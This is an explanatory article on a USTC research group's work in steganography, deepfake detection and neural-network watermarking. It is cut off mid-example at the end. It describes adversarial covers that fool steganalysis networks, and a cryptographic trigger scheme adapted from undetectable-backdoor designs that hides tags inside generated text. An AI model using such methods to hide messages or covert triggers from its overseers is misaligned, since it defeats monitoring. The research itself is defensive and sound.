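# Nenghai Yu's research group at USTC: deepfakes, watermarking and model protection

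## The group, its laboratories and its former students

Nenghai Yu (俞能海) is a professor in Hefei at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), which the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded and still supervises. His field is multimedia security, which covers hiding information in images, sound and text, detecting forged media, and tracing where a file or a neural network came from. Yu earned his first degree at Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications in 1987, a master's at Tsinghua University in 1992 and a doctorate at USTC in 2004. According to his undated author page on DeepAI, a website that collects AI papers, he also directs USTC's Information Processing Center.

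Most of Nenghai Yu's published security research comes from a team he runs with another professor, Weiming Zhang. Two younger researchers, Kejiang Chen and Wenbo Zhou, are frequent co-authors. "The group" below means these four and the USTC staff and students who publish with them on security.

Understanding the group's work requires a few terms. Information hiding means placing a message inside an image, a recording or a text so that nobody notices it. Steganography is information hiding in which the message's existence must stay secret, so someone who inspects a photograph, for example, should be unable to tell that it carries one. A watermark is a hidden mark that shows where content or a model came from, and it should survive later changes to the file, such as compression or cropping, and attempts to remove it. Black-box access to a model means being able to send it inputs and read its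 outputs without seeing its weights, the internal numbers set by training. Anyone who uses a commercial AI service over the internet has this kind of access, including a company that suspects a rival's service of running on a stolen copy of its model.

### From image search to hidden messages

Yu worked on image search before he turned to security. In the 2000s search engines found images mostly through the words around them, and researchers wanted to measure similarity from the images themselves. Yu worked on this with Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. In *Flickr Distance* (2008), Lei Wu, Xian-Sheng Hua, Yu and colleagues measured how closely two concepts resemble each other visually. They collected photographs of each concept from the photo-sharing site Flickr and fitted a statistical model of its typical visual patterns. The distance between two concepts is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon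 divergence between their models, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. An older measure, Google distance, relied on how often two words appear together on web pages, so it could rate two things as close even if they look nothing alike.

Information hiding draws on some of the same knowledge, since changing an image unnoticed requires a good statistical description of ordinary images. The group's work on it goes back at least to the mid-2010s. Yuanzhi Yao, then a doctoral student at USTC, wrote with Zhang and Yu about hiding messages in the motion vectors of compressed video, which describe how blocks of the picture move from one frame to the next.

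After steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, moved to neural networks, the group began to attack those networks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) filed a patent application on one such attack, *针对隐写分析神经网络的对抗安全载体生成方法* (roughly, "generating adversarially secure covers against steganalysis neural networks"). It uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The sender first adjusts the cover, the innocent image that will carry the message, to make the detector more confident that the image is clean, and then embeds the message. This approach involves studying how neural networks fail, which is closely related to the group's later work on deepfakes, stolen models and the output of image generators.

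### The senior members

Weiming Zhang received his doctorate from the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute in 2005, according to his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Weiming Zhang 0001*). Many of the group's papers list him and Yu as the last two authors.

Kejiang Chen specialises in steganography, much of it with a proof of security. Such a proof shows that no efficient test can tell message-carrying outputs from ordinary ones noticeably better than guessing, usually assuming that some underlying cryptography is secure. In 2024 Chen co-developed a public-key version based on elliptic curves. Public-key schemes let two parties communicate without first agreeing on a secret, which is awkward to do when they are trying to hide that they are communicating at all. Gaussian Shading, the group's 2024 watermark for image generators, is based on the same standard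 of undetectability.

Wenbo Zhou works mostly on faces. The USTC profile *Wenbo Zhou* describes a career spent almost entirely in Hefei, with a doctorate from 2014 to 2019, a postdoctoral post until July 2021, a research post after that, and an associate professorship since April 2024. Zhou led the team that took second place in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. According to the profile, Zhou has also made a real-time face-swapping and voice-changing system that won first place in two Chinese competitions, and a digital double of the late rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, first shown at the Zhongguancun Forum in May 2023. Researchers in this field often build both forgeries and detectors, because a detector needs good forgeries to learn from.

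Qi Chu, an associate professor, has a slightly different focus from the rest of the group. USTC lists Chu's subjects as computer vision (including object detection, tracking and re-identification) and AI security (including the detection of forged faces).

### A byline that spans several fields

Yu's publication record is much wider than the group's. In dblp's *BibTeX records* for Yu, the entries for 2024 run to about August of that year and include 19 journal articles. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

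| Subject | Articles | Recurring co-authors | Yu's place in the byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steganography and its detection | 6 | Kejiang Chen and Weiming Zhang on all six | Last |
| Quantum networks | 5 | Kaiping Xue, Jian Li, Qibin Sun and Jun Lu on all five | Third from last |
| Other security | 4 | Weiming Zhang on three | Last |
| Computer vision and image editing | 4 | Wenbo Zhou and Weiming Zhang on two, Qi Chu on the other two | Last on three, second to last on one |

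The quantum papers concern entanglement distribution: how a network supplies distant users with pairs of particles in a shared quantum state, and how it routes requests around congestion. They are unrelated to watermarks or deepfakes, and none of the group's other three senior members co-wrote any of them. Yu's connection to this work is through Kaiping Xue, a professor in the same school, whom USTC also lists as director of its Network and Information Center.

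The vision papers include work on person re-identification, which means recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. One of the 2024 articles, whose co-authors include Chu and Bin Liu, covers cases where the person has changed clothes. Yu's conference papers from that year also cover other subjects, including detecting small targets in infrared images and using language models to generate human movement.

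Yu is not the first author of any of the 19 articles. In computer science, the first author is usually whoever did most of the work, often a doctoral student, and the last is usually a senior researcher who supervised it or heads the laboratory. So Yu's name at the end is decent evidence that a paper came from his part of USTC, but not that he had the idea.

Even looking at both the first and last authors can be misleading. *GenderCARE*, a 2024 framework for measuring and reducing gender bias in language models, lists Kunsheng Tang first and Yu last of ten authors. The corresponding author, who answers for the paper to its readers, is Jie Zhang, a former student who had left for Singapore by then.

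University profiles need the same caution. Zhou's includes the development of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program that is among the world's best-known deepfake tools and has more than 46,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its repository belongs to Ivan Perov, a developer outside USTC. Zhou is one of several people who wrote a paper about the program with Perov, so the profile should not be taken to mean that DeepFaceLab came from USTC.

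### The laboratories

The group appears under several laboratory names. On Zhou's profile, USTC describes two of them, the Information Processing Center and the AICS Lab (whose Chinese name translates roughly as Intelligent Cognitive Security Laboratory), as the research group of Yu and Zhang.

The public information about the founding and purpose of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) Key Laboratory of Electromagnetic Space Information comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank whose funders include the Australian Department of Defence. ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker* rates the military ties of more than 180 Chinese institutions. An older copy of the tracker's data, *china defence universities*, hosted by Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre (CIRCL), lists the laboratory under major defence laboratories. According to this copy,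 CAS established the laboratory in 2012 as its "first university-based defence laboratory", to work on topics including cryptography, electromagnetic fields and microwave technology.

No Chinese document has come to light that confirms or contradicts this claim. ASPI's entry names no director for the laboratory and describes none of its projects, and the laboratory's leadership remains undocumented. The entry classes USTC as a civilian university but adds that several of its laboratories support defence-related and dual-use research. The only professor it singles out for work with the defence industry is the quantum physicist Pan Jianwei, and it does not mention Yu or his colleagues. If ASPI is right, the group's members have held an affiliation with a laboratory that has a defence mission, but the affiliation alone does not show whether any given paper of theirs on watermarks or deepfakes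 served that mission.

In December 2023 a paper from the group still listed the CAS laboratory, together with a provincial laboratory for cyberspace security, but the group's papers from 2024 and 2025 list the Anhui Province Key Laboratory of Digital Security instead. The Academy may have reorganised or closed its laboratory, the province may have renamed its own, or the researchers may have begun to list a different one of their affiliations. Public sources don't establish which of these happened. dblp still lists the CAS laboratory as Weiming Zhang's affiliation, but bibliographies are slow to remove old affiliations, so this is weak evidence that the laboratory still exists in its old form.

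### The doctoral programme with Microsoft

Yu's ties to Microsoft Research Asia continued after the image-search work, largely through a joint doctoral programme. USTC awarded the degree, and each student had at least one supervisor at the company and one at the university. Students could spend most of the doctorate at Microsoft.

In an undated profile on Microsoft's website, Dongdong Chen names Yu as one of his three advisers, along with Gang Hua and Lu Yuan, who were both then at Microsoft. Yi Ma and Jian Sun had also supervised him early on. Chen was a research intern at Microsoft for five years before the company hired him in May 2019. All three advisers co-wrote his paper *StyleBank* (2017), which presents a way to redraw photographs in the style of a painting. It stores each style in its own set of filters inside one network, so a user can add a new style without retraining the rest.

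Yingce Xia was a doctoral student from 2013 to 2018. Microsoft lists two supervisors, Tie-Yan Liu of Microsoft Research Asia and Yu. Xia had studied information security at USTC as an undergraduate but went into machine translation, and co-wrote *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016) with Yu, Liu and others. The method trains two translation models together, say English to French and French to English. The first translates an English sentence, and a separate language model scores how natural the French sounds. The second translates it back, and the training procedure scores how well the result matches the original. Both scores are rewards for improving the two models, so after initial training on some human translations, they can keep learning from untranslated text.

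Both dissertation topics have little to do with hiding information but closely match the Microsoft supervisors' interests. This suggests that Microsoft set the direction of the research, though the programme has no published rule to that effect.

Xia later left security research. His team took first place in four translation directions at WMT 2019, the main annual machine translation competition, with a multi-agent version of dual learning. He is now a principal researcher at Microsoft Research AI4Science, the company's unit for AI in the natural sciences, where he works on generative models for science and language.

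Chen continued to work in both fields. His Microsoft profile lists him as a senior researcher in the company's Cloud + AI division, with interests in image generation, learning general representations of images, adversarial learning and the protection of models as intellectual property. By early 2025 he was in Microsoft's generative-AI organisation. He also kept publishing with the Hefei group, and in 2024 he and Hua co-wrote a paper with Yu and Weiming Zhang on making networks that recognise 3D point clouds harder to fool. Chen had earlier been second author of the group's first papers on watermarking neural networks, and through him the Microsoft programme contributed to the group's security work.

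### Former students who stayed in security

Jie Zhang, the first author of those watermarking papers, came to USTC in 2017 from the China University of Geosciences in Beijing and finished a doctorate in 2022. Yu, Weiming Zhang and Huamin Feng were the advisers, and Chen and Jing Liao, of City University of Hong Kong, were close collaborators. After a fellowship at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Jie Zhang joined the Centre for Frontier AI Research at A*STAR, a Singapore government research agency, in August 2024. Jie Zhang still works largely on how to mark, trace and protect models and what they generate, and still publishes regularly with students in Hefei, often as corresponding author.

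Kai Zeng received a bachelor's degree (2019) and a doctorate (2024) from USTC. VIPP Group's *Kai Zeng*, a page from the image-security group at the University of Siena, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher there, with interests in information hiding and multimedia security. The page does not name his doctoral supervisor, but his link to Yu's group is clear enough from his publications. In 2024 he was first author of a paper with Kejiang Chen, Weiming Zhang, Yu and others on steganography in images from generators that the sender can access only as a black box.

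Yuanzhi Yao, who worked on motion vectors, is the earliest of these students and has stayed nearest to USTC. According to Hefei University of Technology's *Yuanzhi Yao*, Yao was a doctoral student at USTC from 2011 to 2017, with a year at the University of California, Berkeley, and then held research posts at USTC until October 2022. Yao is now an associate professor at Hefei University of Technology, in the same city, and still works on multimedia security.

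## Detecting and disrupting deepfakes from 2020

A deepfake is an image, video or recording of a person made or altered with a neural network. The group's deepfake work covers three kinds of face forgery. Face swapping puts one person's face on another's head. Face reenactment keeps the person but changes the expression or lip movements, so that a politician can appear to give a different speech. Attribute editing changes a single feature, such as hair colour.

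The obvious way to detect a forged face is to train a neural network on many real and forged pictures to estimate the probability that a new picture is forged. Such a classifier usually does very well on forgeries from the programs that made its training examples. Few detectors do well on forgeries from other programs, as Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Generalizing Face Forgery Detection with High-frequency Features*. Each forgery program leaves small traces of its own, for example in skin texture or along the line where it blends the new face into the old picture. The network learns to use whatever traces separate the real pictures from the forged ones in its training set, and a different program may not leave those traces. The traces are also faint, so compressing or resizing a video can remove them.

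### Second place in Facebook's challenge

Facebook, Microsoft and others launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge in December 2019 to find detectors that could handle unfamiliar forgeries. The USTC team, WM, came second. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) lists the team's score on hidden test videos as 0.42842, just behind the winner's 0.42798 (lower is better). USTC (2020) announced a prize of $300,000 and named Yu and Weiming Zhang as the team's leaders. The team's code page, *kaggle dfdc*, lists Hanqing Zhao, Hao Cui and Wenbo Zhou as members.

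WM had been 37th on the public leaderboard. It rose partly because other teams were disqualified. Facebook ruled out the top two teams in the provisional standings over their use of outside data, according to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020).

The score is the log loss, the average of −ln *p* over all videos, where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers "50%" scores about 0.69. The hidden set had 10,000 clips, half made for the challenge with paid actors and half from the internet. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) gives separate scores for the two halves. On the clips made for the challenge, WM scored 0.1787, the same as a detector that always gives the correct answer a probability of 84%. On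 the internet clips it scored 0.6805, which corresponds to 51%.

That second figure makes WM's detector look slightly worse than it was, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. When its threshold was strict enough to catch only a tenth of the internet deepfakes, 93% of the clips it flagged were fake. At a threshold loose enough to catch nine tenths, this fell to 58%. The other leading teams had similar trouble. Meta AI gives the winner's accuracy on the hidden set as 65.18%, and no entrant reached 70%.

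WM's system found the faces in a video and classified each one separately. The team had started with a plain two-class classifier, then switched to WS-DAN, a method that learns which parts of a face matter most to its decision. Training also uses altered copies of each picture that emphasise those parts or leave them out, so that the model learns to use other clues as well.

### Looking at several parts of the face

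Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) took this idea further in *Multi-attentional Deepfake Detection*. They compared detecting deepfakes to telling apart two similar bird species that may differ only in the shape of the beak. A plain classifier averages its evidence over the whole picture, so a small local difference can get lost.

Their network examines several regions of an image separately. The image passes through EfficientNet-B4, a standard network whose early layers respond to fine detail and whose later layers respond to larger structures such as eyes and mouths. A small module uses the output of a later layer to produce four attention maps, which are grids of weights showing where to look. The system extracts fine texture from an early layer by subtracting a locally averaged copy of the features, which leaves only the rapid variations, and then strengthens the result with a few more layers.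 It multiplies the texture by each map to get a separate description of each region. The final classifier receives these descriptions and a summary of the deepest layer.

Nobody tells the network which regions to look at, and without further guidance all four maps tend to settle on the same one. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss, the regional independence loss:

$$L_{RIL} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \max\left(\lVert V_j^i - c_j\rVert - m_{in}(y_i),\ 0\right) + \sum_{k \neq l} \max\left(m_{out} - \lVert c_k - c_l\rVert,\ 0\right)$$

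$V_j^i$ is the description that map *j* extracts from image *i*, and $c_j$ is a running average of that map's descriptions over many images. The first sum penalises a description that is too far from its map's average, which keeps each map on the same part of the face across images. The allowed distance $m_{in}$ depends on the image's label $y_i$. It is 0.05 for real faces and 0.1 for fakes, since forgeries come from several programs and vary more. The second sum penalises any two averages less than $m_{out}$ = 0.2 apart, which pushes the maps towards different regions.

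Maps that focus on separate regions can still respond to the same kind of clue, such as the outlines of facial features. So for each training image the system also picks one map at random and blurs the picture where that map is strongest, which forces the other maps to rely on evidence elsewhere.

The main test used FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 real videos with four forged versions of each. The detector reached 97.60% accuracy on the high-quality videos, compared with 96.63% for plain EfficientNet-B4. On heavily compressed videos, it reached 88.69%, below the 90.43% of F3-Net, a detector that works on image frequencies. Zhao and colleagues attributed the weaker result to compression, which destroys the texture their method needs.

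Even 97.60% would be far too low for screening everything people upload. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that fewer than one in a million ordinary videos may be a deepfake. At that rate, a detector that caught every deepfake and wrongly flagged only 1% of real videos would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each deepfake.

The harder test trained detectors on FaceForensics++ and tested them on Celeb-DF, a separate collection of celebrity deepfakes. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture, so guessing gives 50%.

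| Detector | FaceForensics++ (AUC, %) | Celeb-DF (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EfficientNet-B4 | 99.70 | 64.29 |
| F3-Net | 98.10 | 65.17 |
| Multi-attentional | 99.80 | 67.44 |
| Two Branch | 93.18 | 73.41 |

On the unfamiliar fakes in Celeb-DF, the new design scored about three points higher than the plain classifier, but still 32 points lower than it did on FaceForensics++. Two Branch scored highest of the four on Celeb-DF and lowest on FaceForensics++. The extra maps seem to have contributed little to the new design's gain. A version with a single map, without the new loss or the blurring, reached 67.30 on Celeb-DF, almost the same as the full system. A version with several maps but without those two additions reached only 64.86, so the additions mostly offset the drop caused by the extra maps.

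Zhao and colleagues, who identify themselves as team WM, also report a log loss of 0.1679 on the challenge data, better than all five winning entries. That score covers only the clips made for the challenge. Facebook did not release the internet clips, which every leading team had found difficult.

### Comparing the inner and outer face

In *Protecting Celebrities from DeepFake with Identity Consistency Transformer* (2022), Dong, Bao and colleagues looked for a clue that all face swaps share. Xiaoyi Dong, a USTC student, did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, and Weiming Zhang and Yu were among the co-authors. Face-swapping programs replace the inner face (eyes, nose and mouth) but leave the outer face, such as its contour, mostly unchanged, so a swapped picture contains parts of two people's faces.

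Ordinary face recognition cannot make this comparison, because it relies mostly on the inner face. Dong and colleagues trained a transformer, a network that relates all patches of an image to one another, to produce two lists of numbers per picture, one for the identity of the inner face and one for that of the outer face. The detector then measures the distance between the two lists, and a large distance means the picture is probably a face swap.

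The training pictures came from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of 10 million photographs of a million people. The researchers took pictures of two people in similar poses, cut out the inner face from one, matched its colour to the other and pasted it on. They trained the network to identify both people. An additional loss term made the network's descriptions of a person's inner face in one picture and the same person's outer face in another more similar. Without this term, AUC on the second version of Celeb-DF fell from 85.71% to 51.48%, close to guessing.

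None of these training pictures came from a deepfake program. The method assumes only that the inner and outer faces belong to different people, which is true of any face swap, whatever software made it. Blurring and compression also damage identity less than fine texture, although severe random noise still hurt the detector. The table compares the detector's AUC with that of Face X-ray, an earlier detector of blending traces, on four collections that Face X-ray was not trained on.

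| Test collection | Face X-ray | Identity method | Identity method with reference photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepFake Detection | 94.14 | 84.13 | 93.17 |
| DeeperForensics | 72.35 | 93.57 | 99.25 |
| Celeb-DF, version 1 | 74.76 | 81.43 | 96.41 |
| Celeb-DF, version 2 | 75.39 | 85.71 | 94.43 |

On the Google collection, the method did worse than a detector that looks for traces. It did much better on the other three, whose forgeries have fewer visible flaws.

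The results in the last column rely on genuine photographs of likely targets. Suppose a video puts a senator's face on an actor's head. The system searches its reference photos for the closest inner face, finds the senator, and checks whether the senator's outer face matches the one in the video. It also searches starting from the outer face, which works better because the forger has usually left that part untouched.

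These higher scores depend on the reference set already containing the people who appear in the tests. Dong and colleagues built it from the real videos in the test collections. When they removed enough people from the set, the results fell below those of the version without references. The method suits celebrities, as the title suggests, and is much less useful for people with few public photographs.

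A more basic limit is that the method detects only mismatched identities. Dong and colleagues say their detector may miss reenactments, in which both parts of the face belong to the same person. It would presumably miss fully generated faces for the same reason.

### Spoiling a forgery in advance

Detection can catch a forgery only after it exists, and perhaps after it has spread. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Initiative Defense against Facial Manipulation*, tried to make forgery fail. Their system adds a faint pattern to a photo or video before its owner publishes it. The pattern is meant to go unnoticed by people but damage the output of a program that tries to manipulate the face.

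The defender does not have the forger's model, so the system trains a stand-in for it, along with a second network that generates the protective pattern. Each round of training has two stages:

1. The stand-in practises the manipulation, such as changing hair colour, on clean photos.
2. The pattern generator alters the photos and learns to push the stand-in's output as far as possible from what it would have been on the clean version. Another network penalises changes that make the protected photo look unnatural.

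Huang and colleagues train both networks together from scratch. When they started with a fully trained stand-in instead, the pattern generator met its objective almost immediately and then stopped improving.

For attribute editing, they counted a defence as successful when the damage to the forged picture passed a fixed threshold. They tested the defence on four designs of forger's network, with the same edit as in training and with a different one, and it succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases. An earlier method by Ruiz and colleagues, which calculates a separate pattern for each photo using the internals of a known model, succeeded in 0% to 54%.

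Reenactment needs a different kind of protection. The forger trains a new model on footage of the victim, so the pattern has to spoil that training. On a video of a speech by Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, the success rate was 94% to 100% across five network designs. Three of the five produced poor reenactments anyway, and Huang and colleagues counted those as successes. The other two designs are more informative. Training the networks in alternation raised the success rate from 34% to 100% on one and from 61% to 94% on the other. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single video.

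A damaged forgery can still do harm. *ID-Guard* (2024), which proposes a defence of the same type, warns that public figures often remain recognisable in the damaged picture. It also names image-repair software as a threat to such defences. The protection does nothing for photographs already online, which include most photographs of politicians and actors.

### Making face swaps as well as detecting them

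Members of the group have also helped to develop and publicise face-swapping tools. *DeepFaceLab*, by Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), described a tool whose code had been public since 2018. ("Petrov" is Ivan Perov under another spelling.) Kunlin Liu of USTC was the corresponding author and Weiming Zhang the last author, but Yu was not an author. According to the reference in *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), a benchmark for deepfakes of people talking, the 2023 journal version lists Liu first and adds Wenbo Zhou. For *ControlFace* (2024), another face-swapping method, dblp lists Yu as last author, with Zhou, Liu and Weiming Zhang among the co-authors.

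Petrov and colleagues give two main reasons for publishing such work. Detectors need realistic forgeries to train on, and people who know how convincing a fake can be are harder to fool. The first reason has some merit, since Facebook's challenge data included DeepFaceLab's output and most of the fakes in it came from the same general type of model.

The case against the tool is that it helps forgers at least as directly. Petrov and colleagues list harassment and misinformation among the dangers of deepfakes, yet they advertise that their program runs on a graphics card with 2 GB of memory. Researchers can also share forgeries without sharing the software that makes them, as Facebook did with clips of actors who had agreed to take part. The identity method from Dong and colleagues learned to detect face swaps without any deepfakes in its training data, so fewer detectors need better forgeries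 than the argument for the tool implies.

The USTC authors' share of any harm from DeepFaceLab is probably small, since the program was in wide use before they wrote about it. *ControlFace* is harder to excuse on these grounds because it is a new method published under the group members' own names. Its value for defence depends on whether detectors improve when trained on its output.

### Since 2022

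The group's published scores for these methods date from 2021 and 2022 and are a poor guide to how the methods would perform today. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) and *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a larger successor to Celeb-DF, both cite the multi-attentional detector as earlier work. But there are no known results from testing it, the identity method or the protective patterns against generators from 2025 or 2026.

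There are reasons to expect poor results. The multi-attentional detector lost a third of its AUC on a dataset that was already public when Zhao and colleagues published, and the output of newer generators differs much more from its training data. The identity method would probably struggle with many of the talking-head videos that *TalkingHeadBench* covers, because animating a picture of one person leaves no mismatch to find. Detecting deepfakes in degraded footage also remains a research problem, and *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest on it that drew 337 participants.

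Members of the group have continued to work on forged faces. Zhou and Qi Chu co-wrote *Inclusion 2024 · Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a report on a later contest that attracted 1,500 teams and covered manipulated sound as well as pictures. Zhou, Hanqing Zhao, Weiming Zhang and Yu also co-wrote *FaceRSA* (2024), on encrypting the identity in images of faces. After the 2020 challenge, Meta AI suggested that part of the answer might be evidence of where a picture came from. The group's later watermarks for generated images are one way to supply that evidence.

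## Proving ownership of neural networks, 2020 to 2023

If a company sells access to a neural network over the internet, a rival can train a copy without breaking into the company's servers, by sending the service thousands of inputs and training on the saved input-output pairs. A customer can resell the access under another name, and someone may steal the weights outright. Model watermarking is meant to help the owner prove ownership in such cases.

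How an owner can check a suspected model depends on their access to it. With the weights, they can inspect or modify the model directly, but getting the weights usually requires a court order. With black-box access, they can send chosen inputs and look for particular replies. With only the model's outputs, they must look for a mark in the outputs themselves, which works for images and long texts but not for a classifier that returns a single label. Between 2020 and 2023 the group published a method for each situation.

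### A mark in every output

Early work on protecting models dealt with classifiers. In *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) turned to networks that output images, such as those that remove rain from photographs or ribs from chest X-rays. Training data for these networks is expensive because every pixel of the target image has to be correct.

Their method hides the same mark in every picture the service returns. If the correct output is *b* and the mark is *δ*, customers receive roughly *b* + *δ*. A copy trained on these pictures is wrong by *δ* on every training example if it produces only *b*. Training therefore pushes the copy to add *δ* to everything it produces, which removes the error.

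The mark is a small picture, such as a logo. An embedding network hides the logo in a clean output without visibly changing the output, and an extraction network recovers the logo. Zhang and colleagues trained the two together, along with a third network that tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. They also trained the extraction network to return a blank for unmarked pictures, because otherwise it tended to produce the logo from unmarked pictures too, which would make the logo useless as evidence.

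A copy's outputs are slightly degraded, and an extraction network trained only on clean marked pictures could not find the mark in them. The researchers therefore trained a copy of their own and fine-tuned the extraction network on its outputs. To test it, they trained copies as a thief would, using four network designs. The table shows how often they recovered the mark from these copies' outputs.

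| Design of the copy | Rib removal | Rain removal | Either task, without the fine-tuning | Either task, older 64-bit watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 92% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual, 9 blocks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual, 16 blocks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| UNet | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The fine-tuning used only a UNet copy, so the other three rows are the better test. When the thief trained with a different loss function, the results were 86% to 100%.

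None of these copies was trained on randomly cropped, rotated or resized pictures, although people who train image networks routinely alter their pictures in these ways. The journal version, *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (2021), acknowledges cropping and resizing as a weakness. In *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that with these changes, watermark recovery fell to 0% for every design and every loss function. A thief could therefore have defeated the 2020 watermark without knowing that it existed. Random cropping puts the mark in a different place each time, so the copy cannot predict it and treats it as noise.

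Their replacement ties the mark to the picture's content by filling the edges of objects with a faint colour that encodes the owner's message, so the mark moves with the picture. Recovery rose to between 95% and 99% in all but one setting, where it reached 57%. This fixed the accidental failure, but deliberate attacks still work. With only black-box access, An, Hua and colleagues removed the marks of a 2024 version of the method in 100% of cases (*Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering*, 2025). A thief who first removes the marks from the pictures can train an unmarked copy.

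### Passports

A thief who has a model's weights can also add their own watermark to the model and claim to own it, which researchers call an ambiguity attack. An earlier defence made the model work properly only with a secret input, the passport, but it required changes to the network that made it less accurate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a way to avoid those changes in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* (2020).

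Most image networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them and then apply a learned multiplier and offset. The method trains a second branch in each of these layers, and this branch's multiplier and offset depend on both the passport and the weights of the previous layer. The owner removes the secret branches before releasing the model. In a dispute, the owner puts them back into the suspected model, which should then work well with the true passport and badly with any other.

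The method reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes, from 76.60% to 74.40%, or to 76.22% when only the last three normalization layers had passports. The method reads the owner's signature from the signs of certain numbers computed from the weights and the passport. Over 98% of the signature remained after the researchers retrained the model for a different task, and over 90% remained after they deleted 90% of the weights.

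They also tried to forge passports by optimisation, which got the same network to only 7.46%. A later paper by outsiders, *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023), describes a more successful attack that finds working substitute passports using less than 10% of the training data.

### The dishonest reseller

Checking a passport requires access to the model's weights, so Zhang and colleagues suggested querying a suspect model first. For this check, the owner trains the original model to give chosen wrong answers to about 100 secret inputs, called triggers. Most black-box watermarks have worked this way since 2018. The model has to learn the triggers along with its main task, and nobody can prove that this doesn't hurt its performance on the main task.

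Na Zhao, Kejiang Chen, Weiming Zhang and Yu sought that proof in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (2023). They considered a developer who sells access to model A to companies that build applications on it. A dishonest company might advertise a chatbot as running A while using a cheap model B, or it might run A and present it as its own invention.

The first fraud seems to be common. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA security institute in Germany, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. Such checks are probabilistic and cannot show intent,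 but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance.

### A branch beside the model

Zhao and colleagues add the watermark to the model's interface, the software that receives queries and returns answers, without changing the model itself. Every query goes to both the model and a small detector. The interface is normally in what they call the service state and returns the model's own answer to the customer. If the detector detects a trigger, the interface switches to the forensic state and adds evidence of ownership to the answer.

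The triggers rely on a message authentication code (MAC), a standard cryptographic tool that computes a short tag, σ = Mac*ₖ*(*x*), from a secret key *k* and a message *x*. Anyone with the key can check a tag by recomputing it. An attacker who lacks the key should not be able to produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing the tags of many other messages of their choice. A trigger is a prompt followed by its own tag, written as text. The detector separates the two in each query and checks whether the tag is valid for the prompt.

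The proof first shows that true triggers always work, because the same key and message always give the same tag. It then shows that forging a trigger would require breaking the MAC. If an efficient program could make a new trigger without the key, splitting its output into prompt and tag would give a valid tag for a new message. So if the MAC is secure, an attacker has only a negligible chance of setting off the forensic state. An ordinary customer is even less likely to do so by accident, since a random 512-bit tag has a 1 in 2⁵¹² chance of being correct. All other queries get the model's unaltered answer, so the watermark does not reduce the quality of its answers.

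The formal definition gives the tester slightly too much freedom. It requires that no efficient tester can tell the interface with the branch from the one without it, but it also lets the tester request real triggers. Read literally, it allows a tester to submit one of those triggers and see the evidence. The result holds if the definition rules this out, as the usual definition of a forgery does.

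### Why not a digital signature?

The branch adapts a design for undetectable backdoors by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. Their design used digital signatures, which have a private key for signing and a public key for checking. Zhao and colleagues used a MAC instead, mainly for speed. They timed how long each method takes to check a query, with a plain hash function (a keyless way of turning data into a fixed-length code) as the baseline.

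| Method | Time relative to the hash | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 (hash) | 1 (0.0114 ms) | 512 |
| HMAC-SHA-512 (MAC) | 1.2 | 512 |
| ECDSA (signature) | 64.7 | 326 |
| FALCON-512 (signature) | 5.3 | 5,520 |

The hash is fastest, but it has no key, so anyone who learned which function the owner used could make triggers. FALCON signatures are too long to hide in a prompt. The case against ECDSA is weaker, because its output is shorter than the MAC's and a check takes about 0.74 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a language model needs seconds to write a reply. Speed matters more for fast image classifiers, where *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports significant overhead from signature-based triggers.

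A signature would also have let the interface hold only the public key, which can be used to recognise triggers but not to make them. With a MAC, anyone who steals the interface's code also gets the key for making triggers. Zhao and colleagues reply that a thief with that much access could find the branch and delete it.

### One query from start to verdict

Suppose the owner of A suspects that a chatbot sold as "B" is really A.

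1. The owner picks a prompt, such as "Anna was filling her bird feeders", and computes its tag.
2. A language model continues the story. At each step a hash of the previous word splits the vocabulary in two, and the next bit of the tag decides which half the next word comes from. The result is a rambling but readable passage about birds.
3. The owner sends the whole text to the chatbot as an ordinary user. The chatbot's operator, who is secretly a customer of A, passes it on to A's interface.
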